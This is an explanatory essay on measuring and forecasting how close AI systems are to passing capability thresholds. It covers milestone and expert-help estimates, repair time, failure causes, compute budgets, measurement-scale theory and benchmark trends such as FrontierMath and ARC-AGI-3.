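Højmark and colleagues used ten tasks, most of them for GPT-4o and a few easier ones for GPT-3.5. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and made 100 attempts at each milestone. When they counted a full run as a pass only if the agent had submitted the right value at every milestone in the right order, the milestone method's confidence interval contained the true pass rate on all but one task.

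Most people who give an agent a task care only about the final result. When Højmark and colleagues graded the same runs by the final answer alone, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the estimate was too low on all ten.

The estimates were too low because the agents often succeeded without following the planned route. In one task, the agent had to work through a series of folders, solving a puzzle in each to find the next file. It reached the right final answer in 79 of 100 runs, but it completed every milestone correctly and in order in only 46 of those. The milestone estimate was 39%, which is reasonable for the planned route but about half the agent's real success rate.

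These tasks suited the method because each stage was meant to depend on the one before. The bias is likely to be worse in open-ended work. A programmer with five bugs to fix can usually start with any of them, so a fixed order of milestones would exclude most of the orders in which the work could be done.

Even a biased set of milestones can show where an agent gets stuck. If the agent completes three stages 95% of the time and a fourth 2% of the time, its developer knows to work on the fourth, whether or not the product of the four rates is an accurate estimate of the overall success rate.

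### Turning expert help into a probability

Phuong and colleagues' other shortcut is for tasks where an agent cannot get past some milestone. At every step, the model writes several next actions, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems to make progress. The further down the list that action is, the more help the expert has given.

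Picking option number *i* multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(*i* × (*i* + 1)). The factor is 1/2 for the first option, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The factors add up to 1 over an endless list, so they can serve as rough advance estimates of the probability that the first useful option is at each position.

Even using the first option multiplies the estimate by 1/2, but the factor should be close to 1 at a step where nearly anything the model writes would work. In one of Højmark and colleagues' tasks, which had eight milestones, the agent had to submit the number 1, then keep doubling it and submitting the result. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert-help estimate was 0.4%, the product of eight factors of 1/2.

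| Task | Actual success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert-help estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Following puzzles through folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Debugging a program | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| Modifying a script twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Estimates of the success rate based on expert help were too low on all ten tasks. They also put tasks in the wrong order, so evaluators can't correct them by multiplying by a constant. The estimates implied that the agent was four times as likely to modify the script as to solve the freon problem, when it was about thirty times less likely.

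Each expert-help estimate came from only three runs, so the individual figures are rough. More runs would not remove the bias, and Højmark and colleagues argue that no conversion table could remove it either. They consider an easy task with trivial steps added, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug. Each added step halves the estimate but barely changes how often the agent succeeds. With enough steps, the easy task has the same estimate as a truly hard one, so no table could convert that estimate into the right success rate for both.

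An expert could instead judge which options would make progress and use their share of all the options as the step's success rate. Trivial steps would then add almost nothing to the measured distance. This variant would still not account for cases where the model recovers from a bad choice, and it would take more of the expert's time.

Højmark and colleagues recommend adapting methods that engineers and physicists use to estimate the probability of very rare events. In one, multilevel splitting, researchers start many attempts, discard those furthest from the event and replace them with copies of the others, which then continue at random. They repeat this until some attempts reach the event, then calculate its probability from the share of attempts that survived each round. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a version of this to language models,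 using their internal activations. The method wrongly estimated a probability of zero less often than ordinary sampling did, and its estimates were often better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally.

Splitting relies on a measure of which attempts are closest to the event. If that measure is poor, the researchers will copy the wrong attempts and may need many more to get a usable answer. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

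### Timing the repair

For someone who wants a finished piece of work, the most natural measure of a failure is how long it would take to fix. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 estimated this time for code written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 18 tasks came from two large open-source projects, whose developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours on each. The model's code passed all the automated tests in 38% of runs. METR reviewed 15 pieces of the code by hand and judged that none was good enough to add to the project as it stood.

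METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes overall to bring the code up to standard, and 26 minutes if it had passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole job originally took. These averages imply about 48 minutes for code that failed the tests. Passing the tests therefore saved about 22 minutes of repair, less than the 26 minutes still needed.

Only four of the reviewed pieces had passed the automated tests. METR calls the estimates very rough, and the original developers did not make them. The projects also had high standards. All four pieces lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation, but these flaws would matter much less in a script meant to be run once. One of the four had a fault in its core function that the automated tests had missed.

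Repair time can be short even when the model is far from doing the work unaided. An editor can correct "it's" to "its" in a second, but may have to do so in every article a writer submits for twenty years. Predicting whether the model will soon pass by itself also requires knowing whether it repeats the fault.

METR ran a larger study with better judges in March 2026. Four people who maintain open-source projects reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes to code, by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The patches were for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or a model.

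The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. A maintainer's verdict is therefore a noisy test, and some AI patches that narrowly failed would have passed with another reviewer. To adjust for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the automated tests, and acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automated scores.

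The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. The human patches averaged about 90%, although the maintainers rejected nearly a third of them. An AI patch rated 90% could therefore be as good as work the projects had accepted before.

Some patches were rejected for style, and others because they broke other code or did not solve the problem. METR stresses that the models, unlike most human developers, had one attempt and no feedback, and that better instructions might fix many of the faults. It does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do.

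Newer models have since faced stricter tests of the same kind. For its FrontierCode benchmark, the software company Cognition worked with maintainers to write 150 tasks and a list of requirements for each. Some requirements are "blockers", meaning that failing them would stop a merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model at the benchmark's launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks. Cognition has since moved its leaderboard to a new version of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

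A solution that misses any blocker scores zero, however good the rest is. In one task, the model had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Opus 4.8 tended to use the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The warning looked the same to users, but it could break if someone later changed where the function sends its output, so the maintainer had made using the new function throughout a blocker. A person could correct those lines in a minute or two, but the patch scores the same as one that does nothing.

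### Sorting failures by cause

How quickly a fault can be repaired is a separate question from whether it reflects a lack of ability. In guidelines from March 2024, METR proposed sorting an agent's failures into three groups, mainly to estimate what the model could do after moderate further work by its developer.

Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and a fix that works on one task will work on nearly all others. Examples are a bug that cuts off the end of the instructions, a refusal that slight retraining would remove, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. Real failures have no obvious fix. For example, the model may misunderstand a difficult technical idea or lose track of something it read earlier. Trade-offs are failures that are easy to correct on one task, but the correction may cause problems on others. For example, an agent that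 runs out of budget because it checks every step too carefully could check less, but it would then make more mistakes on other tasks.

METR suggests that evaluators use a set of practice tasks to fix as many faults as they reasonably can. If a spurious failure occurs in the final test, METR suggests that they repair it and let the agent continue, run the task again, or count it as a success. Real failures that remain after practice still count as failures. For trade-offs, evaluators can fix them during the test, or try to fix them in practice and accept what remains.

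Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, and a reviewer decides that 15 of its failures are spurious, 20 are real and 5 are trade-offs. Counting the spurious failures as passes raises the score to 75, and adding the trade-offs raises it to 80. But an agent that failed a task because its instructions were cut off might also have failed with the full instructions. If the agent reran the 15 tasks and passed them at the same rate as the other 85, about 71%, its score would be about 71 rather than 75, so rerunning the tasks is much safer than counting them as passes.

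Sorting failures into spurious and real also depends on judgement. METR lists three signs of a spurious failure: an attentive person without expertise could spot and correct it, it keeps recurring, and it mostly goes in the same direction. An agent that always underestimates a task's difficulty meets the last condition, while one that errs both ways probably has poor judgement. The failed check in *IDE-Bench* might have been a formatting slip, which would make it spurious, or a misunderstanding of asynchronous code, which would make it real.

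When METR wrote the guidelines, it had not tried the full procedure or confirmed that the three groups behave differently in practice. It describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It suggests asking a second team to improve the agent's score substantially, which would be a good test of the grouping. If the second team easily removes the "real" failures, the first team put them in the wrong group.

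### Spending more on the same system

A system may also fail because it ran out of time or money. In a July 2026 review of capability metrics, METR treats a system's score as a curve that depends on how much the evaluator spends on each attempt. The distance to a pass is then the extra spending needed to reach the threshold. If the curve levels off below the threshold, the system can't pass at any level of spending unless somebody changes it.

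The curves vary greatly between tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models much larger token budgets than usual. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
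|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A model that narrowly failed a FrontierMath threshold at the usual budget might well have passed with more tokens, but extra tokens would hardly have helped on HealthBench. The gains also differed a lot between models. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is between one and two problems.

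Small token budgets lower scores most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A failure at 10 million would therefore provide very little evidence about whether a model could do it. AISI recommends treating a score as a lower bound if the score is still rising with more tokens when the test stops.

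McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in a single attempt and gave credit if any of them was right. This is a fair measure when the user can recognise a correct answer, such as a password that opens a file, but it is far too generous for medical advice. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer from models that received no feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

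Feedback on whether an answer is correct, which few real tasks provide, can affect a score as much as spending does. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the models received this feedback and 9.3 points when they did not.

METR's review also covers cost-of-pass, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. An agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a cost-of-pass of $2,000. This measure can make a system that almost always fails look affordable. It assumes attempts are independent and leaves out the cost of finding the one success among 999 failures.

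Spending curves can rise even when nothing has improved. METR (2026) gave AI agents more than $10,000 in total to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Training times vary slightly from run to run, and the curve records only the best time so far, so lucky runs push it up. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the curves showed steady progress, but METR found no improvement over the starting point when it timed their final versions again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had made real gains, although the original curves overstated those too.

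### Six measurements of one failure

In an invented example, an agent has to move a clinic's 3,000 appointments into a new database without losing any. It loses 12 appointments from the night when the clocks went back, so it fails. The clinic's developers try all six methods.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | First pass on attempt 50, so an estimated rate of 2% |
| Milestones | No success in 100 attempts at converting the dates, so an estimate of zero |
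| Expert help | About 1 in 25,000 |
| Repair time | 5 minutes, compared with 6 hours for the whole job |
| Cause | Fixed by one added instruction, probably a trade-off |
| Extra spending | Still 2% with ten times the budget |

The milestone estimate is zero because, in its one successful run, the agent copied the dates unchanged and skipped the conversion. The expert-help estimate is tiny because the job had 12 steps. The expert chose the model's first option at 11 of them and its third at the other, and (1/2)¹¹ × 1/12 is about 1 in 25,000. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the agent succeeds. The 2% is better, but it is based on a single pass, so the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 7%.

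The extra budget made no difference because the agent had not detected that anything was missing. When the developers told it that the new database was 12 appointments short, it found the fault and passed in 7 of 10 attempts on the original budget. An instruction to check for clock changes worked nearly as well, but it made the agent waste time on jobs without dates, so the developers called the failure a trade-off.

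A clinic with a developer could use the agent today, provided that someone counts the appointments afterwards, because the agent would save most of a 6-hour job even after 5 minutes of repair. A company that wanted to sell the agent to thousands of clinics with no technical staff would have a product that fails 98% of the time. The company could add the instruction about clock changes, but it would have to test the agent on other clinics' records to find out whether there were other such faults.

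## Whether gaps in ability have a unit

The clinic's agent left work that needed five minutes of repair, and it passed about one attempt in 50. Neither the repair time nor the success rate is an amount of ability. The item response curve seems to provide one, since it places systems 3 or 8 units below an item's difficulty. But a gap on that scale is small only in comparison with other gaps, and the comparison makes sense only if a unit stands for the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale.

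### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Finishing positions in a race form an ordinal scale. They show who beat whom, but the runner in second place might have lost by a hundredth of a second or by a minute. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal differences represent equal amounts, so warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as warming from 20 to 30. Its zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Length and money are ratio scales. They have a true zero, so one plank can be twice as long as another.

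As a count of correct answers, an exam score is a ratio scale too. But a candidate with 60 correct answers does not necessarily know twice as much as one with 30, and going from 30 to 40 may take more or less learning than going from 60 to 70. Ballou (2009) points out in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* that such a count cannot be an interval scale of achievement when some questions are harder than others. Item response theory accounts for difficulty, and some specialists in psychological measurement believe that it produces a true interval scale. Others think its scale is only ordinal, or that the choice of scale is arbitrary.

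### Stretching the ability scale

Suppose three systems have abilities of 0, 2 and 3 on the usual scale, and every item has a discrimination of 1. Now replace each ability and each difficulty with e raised to that power. The order stays the same, and the formula for the curve becomes

chance of passing = ability / (ability + difficulty)

This gives every system the same chance on every item as before.

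| | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability on the usual scale | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability on the stretched scale | 1 | 7.4 | 20.1 |
| Chance of passing an item that matches the middle system | 12% | 50% | 73% |

The gap between the middle and strongest systems is half as large as the gap between the weakest and the middle on the usual scale, but about twice as large on the stretched scale. No set of passes and fails could be evidence for one scale over the other, because both scales predict exactly the same results. The same is true of any stretch that preserves order, as long as the curve changes to match.

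Frederic Lord, one of the founders of item response theory, found in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (1974) that harder items tended to have steeper curves in all six of his data sets. He called this "unpleasant" and removed the pattern by transforming the ability scale. In the version of his formula that Ballou reproduces, the transformation makes the step from 1 to 2 about three times as large as the step from −2 to −1, although the two were equal on the original scale. Lord saw no firm basis for preferring the original scale.

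### Michell's objection

Lord's argument leaves open the possibility that ability comes in definite amounts that test results cannot reveal. The psychologist Joel Michell doubts that anyone has shown that ability comes in definite amounts. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), he distinguishes showing that an attribute is a quantity from building a procedure to measure it, and argues that psychologists went straight to the second.

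An attribute can have an order without having amounts. People might agree that one apology is more sincere than another and still find it senseless to ask whether the difference is 3 units or 4. If ability is like this, a system can be below a threshold without being any particular distance below it. In *Is psychometrics pathological science*, Michell (2008) writes that he knows of no research programme devoted to testing whether psychological attributes are quantities, and no method for telling a quantity from a mere ordering.

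Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) reply in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* that Michell's charge applies to the older theory based on total scores but is largely irrelevant to item response theory. The best support for an interval scale comes from conjoint measurement theory, whose main results date from the 1960s. Suppose Ann passes an easy item half the time and Ben passes a hard item half the time. Ben's extra ability then exactly offsets the hard item's extra difficulty. If Ben passes the easy item 73% of the time and Cara passes the hard one 73% of the time, Cara's advantage over Ben offsets the same extra difficulty. In that sense, the gap between Ann and Ben equals the gap between Ben and Cara.

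This reasoning relies only on certain chances being equal, so it does not depend on the shape of the curve. It can also fail, because a different pair of items might make the two steps unequal. Ballou therefore rejects the argument that, since a stretched scale fits just as well, ability must be merely ordinal. An arbitrary stretch would lose the information that Ann, Ben and Cara are evenly spaced in ability.

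But abilities that are evenly spaced in this sense can be unevenly spaced in another. Ballou imagines a firm that knows only how much each pairing of worker and machine produces in a day. A measurement theorist uses conjoint measurement to give each worker a productivity score. An engineer then times the work and discovers that output depends only on how much of the day the machine runs and how much of it the worker spends working. The theorist's scores are logarithms of the share of the day each worker is busy. If three workers are busy for 25%, 50% and 100% of the day, the theorist finds two equal gaps, because each step doubles output on every machine. The engineer finds that the second gap is twice as large as the first. Both are right, but a firm that wants to know how many hours it is losing should use the engineer's measure.

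Real tests may not satisfy the conditions. Ballou thinks it very unlikely that they do so exactly, and each person answers too few items for researchers to detect most violations. Test makers also discard items that do not fit their chosen model, so a good fit is partly a result of that selection.

Michell argues that if every item discriminated perfectly, so that everyone above its difficulty always passed and everyone below always failed, the results would show only an order. Ann, Ben and Cara would have no 50% or 73% chances to compare. The supposed interval scale therefore depends on people sometimes failing items they could pass. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals* supports Michell's view, citing an argument by Heine and Heene that the interval scales these models produce are compatible with attributes that are only ordinal. Someone who thinks chance is part of ability,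 as it is in archery, can reasonably be less troubled, because a 73% success rate then contains information that a pass alone does not.

### Equal steps in school mathematics

Ballou uses an example to test whether the usual scale matches what people mean by ability. Two pupils each answer two of seven mathematics questions correctly. The first pupil's questions involve adding and subtracting small numbers, while the second pupil's cover fractions, polynomials, percentages and solid geometry. Ballou asks which pupil has to learn more mathematics to answer all seven.

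According to the item response model behind these questions, both pupils need the same increase in ability. Ballou put the question to 108 staff and students in his university department, and only 15 gave that answer. Another 47 chose the pupil with the harder questions, 13 chose the other pupil, and 33 said there was no determinate answer. The survey was informal, and some people had converted "more mathematics" into the time a pupil would need to learn it. But in doing so, they had replaced a vague quantity with one they could compare.

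The usual scale can also make older pupils seem to stop learning. On one American test from 1981, the average mathematics score rose by 186 points between the first and second years of school and did not rise between the eleventh and twelfth. Older pupils may learn less, or the scale may understate differences at its upper end.

Ballou rescaled the test scores of 98,760 pupils so that the median pupil gained about the same amount every year. The change was mild, and he doubted that many researchers would object to it. On the original scale, a pupil who stayed at the 90th percentile gained 0.95 times as much between the second and third years as one who stayed at the 10th. On the new scale, the higher-scoring pupil gained 7.9 times as much. The choice of scale therefore determines whether a school's strongest pupils appear to progress slightly more slowly than its weakest or much faster, and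 the test results do not establish which scale is right.

### Pass rates and the position of the threshold

Turning scores into passes and fails distorts gaps further. In *The problem with "proficiency"*, Ho (2008) criticised American education policy for comparing groups of pupils by the share who reached a "proficient" score. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread and averages half a standard deviation apart. Only the threshold changes in this table.

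| Threshold, in standard deviations from the weaker group's average | Weaker group passing | Stronger group passing | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below | 84% | 93% | 9 |
| 0.25 above (midway between the averages) | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| 1 above | 16% | 31% | 15 |
| 2 above | 2% | 7% | 4 |

A government that raised the threshold from the midway point to the highest one would appear to cut the gap from 20 points to 4, even if no pupil had learned anything. If it then kept that threshold and both groups improved by 1.75 standard deviations, the gap would appear to grow back to 20 points.

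The distortion also depends on how people compare the two rates. At the midway threshold, the stronger group passes 1.5 times as often as the weaker one. At the highest threshold, the gap in percentage points is smaller, but the stronger group passes almost three times as often. Readers can therefore infer very little about the difference in ability between two groups, or two AI systems, from a 4-point gap in pass rates unless they also know the rates.

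Reporting average scores would avoid having to choose a threshold, but a gap of half a standard deviation still changes if someone stretches the scale. *A Nonparametric Framework for Comparing Trends and Gaps Across Tests* (Ho, 2009) develops comparisons that stay the same under any order-preserving stretch. One such measure is the chance that a random member of the stronger group outscores a random member of the weaker one. Here it is 64%, wherever the threshold lies. It measures how much the groups overlap, so it doesn't show how much a particular pupil would have to learn.

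### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI researchers face the same problem when they graph progress, because the shape of the line depends on the units of the vertical axis. In his August 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that no existing measure provides suitable units. He mainly discusses two measures that people often use to summarize AI progress.

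The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, combines results from about 50 benchmarks and 200 models into a single score for each model. It uses the item response curve, treating a whole benchmark as one item and the percentage score as the chance of passing. The scale's zero and unit are conventions. Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version and 150 on a later one, though the model had not changed.

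More seriously, the size of each gap depends on the assumed curve. With the usual S-shaped curve and a discrimination of 1, a rise in score from 50% to 59% corresponds to about 0.4 units of ability, and a rise from 90% to 99% corresponds to about 2.4. With a straight line, the two rises would be equal. Lewis reports that Epoch AI tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and that it fitted the data about as well as the S-shaped curve. The gap between a score of 90% and a passing threshold of 99% could therefore be the same size as the gap between 50% and 59%, or more than six times as large.

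Lewis accepts that the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture. Replacing each model's score with its rank gives nearly the same graph, with a correlation of about 0.97. The choice of curve matters much more for the gap between two neighbouring models, which is the kind of gap a near-miss involves.

It also matters for claims that progress has sped up. The index rose faster from about mid-2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. Many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time, and Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have discriminations about 1.5 times as high as earlier ones. He suggests that the apparent acceleration may partly reflect a shift towards tests that suited the new models. The index can correct for higher discrimination only if every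 benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. Lewis describes his evidence as far from conclusive, since the models may have improved faster at the same time as the benchmarks became more discriminating.

The sizes of the gaps can't be settled by intuition either. In an early analysis behind the index, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people had found the earlier jump more impressive. The researchers thought that people might have been less impressed by GPT-5 because so many other models had come out in between, or that the analysis had too little data on the oldest models. Lewis thinks the sizes came mostly from the modelling assumptions, so there was no reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

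### Time horizons

METR's time horizons may not avoid these problems, even though minutes of human work have a true zero and equal units, because a ratio scale of task length can fail to be a ratio scale of ability. Lewis gives the example of two successive Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If ability rose in proportion to the horizon, the 426 minutes added by this single update would represent more progress than all earlier work in AI put together.

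On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one step, the same update was 1.3 steps, while going from a one-minute horizon to 293 minutes had taken more than eight. Lewis finds the logarithmic scale more plausible and explains why human working time might grow so quickly. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need tends to multiply instead of growing by a fixed amount. For example, METR's engineers did some tasks about ten times faster than the people it hired to set the reference times, but few would conclude that the engineers had ten times the ability. This difference in speed also means that the length of a "two-hour task" depends on who does it.

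The same results on METR's tasks can look like linear or exponential progress, depending on the measure. Lewis estimates that each extra 6 percentage points in the share of tasks a model completes goes with about one doubling of its time horizon, so steady gains in that share appear as exponential growth in the horizon. He admits that the logarithmic scale may reflect people's intuitions rather than ability itself, much as people sense loudness logarithmically, and that time may be the better measure of ability.

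Suppose a company will use an agent only if its 50% horizon is at least eight hours. Opus 4.5 falls short by 187 minutes, which is 39% of the requirement. The same gap is 0.7 doublings, or roughly 4 percentage points of METR's tasks. It sounds like a near-miss when expressed as 4 points, but not as 39%.

The horizon also depends on how the curve fits easy tasks. Lewis reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%. The extra passes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Passing more tasks doesn't make a model less able, so the horizon cannot be exactly what people mean by ability.

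### Units for a particular purpose

The available units are still useful. In competitive games, the odds of winning form a real ratio scale. On the scale behind chess's Elo ratings, a player with twice the strength has twice the odds against any opponent, and a player with zero strength always loses. The stretched scale in the earlier table works the same way, with items as the opponents, as long as all the items have the same discrimination.

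Odds are most useful when only winning or passing matters, as in a bet. A model that beats another in 99.9% of programming contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but a company would be foolish to pay 1,000 times as much for it on that basis, because the company needs to know how good the model's work will be. Chess engines no longer lose to people, which makes their odds infinite, but few would call them infinitely better at chess.

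Measuring a gap in hours, such as the time needed to repair a failed program, suits a buyer who pays for labour. But the link between those hours and the labour saved has to be checked for each use, because an agent that can complete a five-hour task half the time does not necessarily save anyone five hours. According to Lewis, while time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's estimates of how much AI sped up programmers went from about −20% to +20%, with many caveats.

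Lewis thinks money is probably the least bad measure. The price people will pay for a better model shows how much the gain is worth to them, though not how much ability the model has gained. Ballou considers a similar idea for schools, converting test scores into later earnings or years of education. He objects that the conversion would differ for each outcome, that the data might take years to arrive and that much of the value of education has no price. These objections are strong against a universal scale, but weaker when someone cares about a single outcome and can measure it, such as whether an apprentice will wire a house safely.

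A scale that is perfect for one purpose may be poor for another. A reader of Lewis's essay pointed out that cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Physicists have good reasons to treat those degrees as equal, but an engineer paying for the cooling does not.

Some gaps can be compared without a unit. If scores rank systems correctly, a system that scores 69 is closer to a threshold of 70 than one that scores 12, because the gap from 69 to 70 lies inside the gap from 12 to 70 however the scale is stretched. People can also confidently rank some gaps when neither contains the other. In Lewis's example, the United States and North Korea differ much more in democracy than Iceland and the United States do. Such judgements become unreliable when the gaps are similar in size or involve different abilities, as when one system fails because it lacks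 medical knowledge and another because it makes arithmetic errors.

"A small gap" can have a definite meaning for a specific purpose. A hospital might call the gap between nurses who scored 69 and nurses who scored 70 small if the two groups make medication errors at nearly the same rate. It would need records of those errors, but would not have to decide how many units of nursing ability separate the two scores.

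## How soon a pass follows a narrow failure

A hospital that considers its nurses only slightly below the required standard may still want to know when they will reach it. That depends on how quickly they are improving:

time to pass = distance / rate of progress

The margin of a failure doesn't show how soon a system will pass, because that also depends on how fast its score is rising. A system that scores 69 against a threshold of 70 and gains a tenth of a point a month will pass in ten months, while one that scores 12 and gains ten points a month will pass in under six.

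The rate of progress usually changes along the way, so a full calculation splits the distance into small pieces, divides each by the rate at that point and adds up the resulting times. This calculation does not need an agreed unit of ability, because stretching part of the scale makes the distance there longer and progress across it faster in the same proportion, which leaves the predicted date of a pass unchanged.

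A forecast that assumes steady progress also depends on the choice of scale, because progress that is steady on one scale is uneven on another. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of about 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, which Epoch tested around January 2026. If the score had kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would have reached 90% in about April 2027. If the odds of solving a problem had kept growing by the same factor, about 1.4 a month, the score would have reached 90% in about October 2026. A model had passed 90% by early September 2026, although on a corrected version of the test.

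Uncertainty about the rate also makes a very late pass more plausible than a very early one. A system that is 12 points short will need 6 months if it gains 2 points a month. Gaining 1 point a month would delay the pass by 6 months, while gaining 3 would bring it forward by only 2. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) found the same lopsided pattern in its forecasts of when AI agents would reach high scores on three benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it forecast a 90% score by January 2028 with standard software around the model, about two years later than with software tuned to maximize the model's performance.

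### Why progress slows down or speeds up

Progress often slows near a threshold because engineers fix the common faults first. Suppose ten common faults cause 90% of a system's failures, a hundred rare ones cause the other 10%, and engineers fix one fault a month. They remove 90% of the failures in the first ten months but need more than eight years to remove the rest.

Rare faults are also hard to find. A fleet of cars that drives 100,000 miles a month will encounter a once-in-a-million-miles problem about every ten months, so its engineers will wait years for a handful of examples. After a repair, they need about 3 million miles without the problem to be 95% confident that it now occurs less than once in a million miles, which would take this fleet two and a half years.

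A new method can instead speed up progress, as when general language models overtook specialised proof systems at the Mathematical Olympiad. Progress can also seem to jump when the score didn't reflect earlier gains, as with all-or-nothing scoring. In both cases, a forecast based on the old rate would put the pass much later than it actually happens.

### Wide failures that closed quickly

| Test | Early result | Later result | Time between |
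|---|---|---|---|
| Desert race for driverless vehicles | 5% of the course, March 2004 | Five vehicles finished, October 2005 | 19 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | Under 1%, March 2026 | 100%, November 2026 | 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1%, March 2026 | 70.3%, November 2026 | Not yet passed |
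| Driverless cars | Steered themselves for 98% of a drive across the US, July 1995 | First public service without drivers, October 2020 | 25 years |

In 2004, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency offered $1 million for the first driverless vehicle to cross a stretch of the Mojave Desert. The course was 142 miles long (Sohn, *Robots on the Road, Again*). The best of the 15 finalists covered a little over 7 miles. In October 2005, 22 of the 23 finalists beat that distance on a new 132-mile course, and five finished it.

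The share of the course left to drive makes the 2004 failure look worse than it was. If a breakdown is equally likely at every mile, a vehicle that averages 7.3 miles between breakdowns will finish a 132-mile course about once in 70 million attempts. For five of 23 vehicles to finish, that average has to rise only twelvefold, to about 87 miles. That takes fewer than four doublings, and the teams had about five months for each. The typical vehicle must have improved by more than this, since 7.3 miles was the best result in 2004, not the average.

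The record score on FrontierMath was about 5% at launch. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3%, a difference of less than one problem. The record later rose to 13% with GPT-5 Pro and 31% with GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%.

Part of the remaining gap came from faults in the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If nobody could have scored on those 19, a perfect mathematician would have got about 62% on the old version. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% before the revision and about 72.5% after it, with no change to the model. Progress was still very fast, but the rise from 5% to 97.6% compares scores from two different versions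 of the test. For this reason, Costa (2026) argues in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that a dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a test and how people run it, as well as about a trend.

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% by solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), explains that Astra solved the only problem that had defeated every earlier model, but missed one that some model had already solved. The miss is therefore more likely due to bad luck than to a lack of ability. Epoch AI had once written that some of these problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

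ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple video games whose rules the player has to work out. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. *Results*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, had expected models to take about a year to master ARC-AGI-3.

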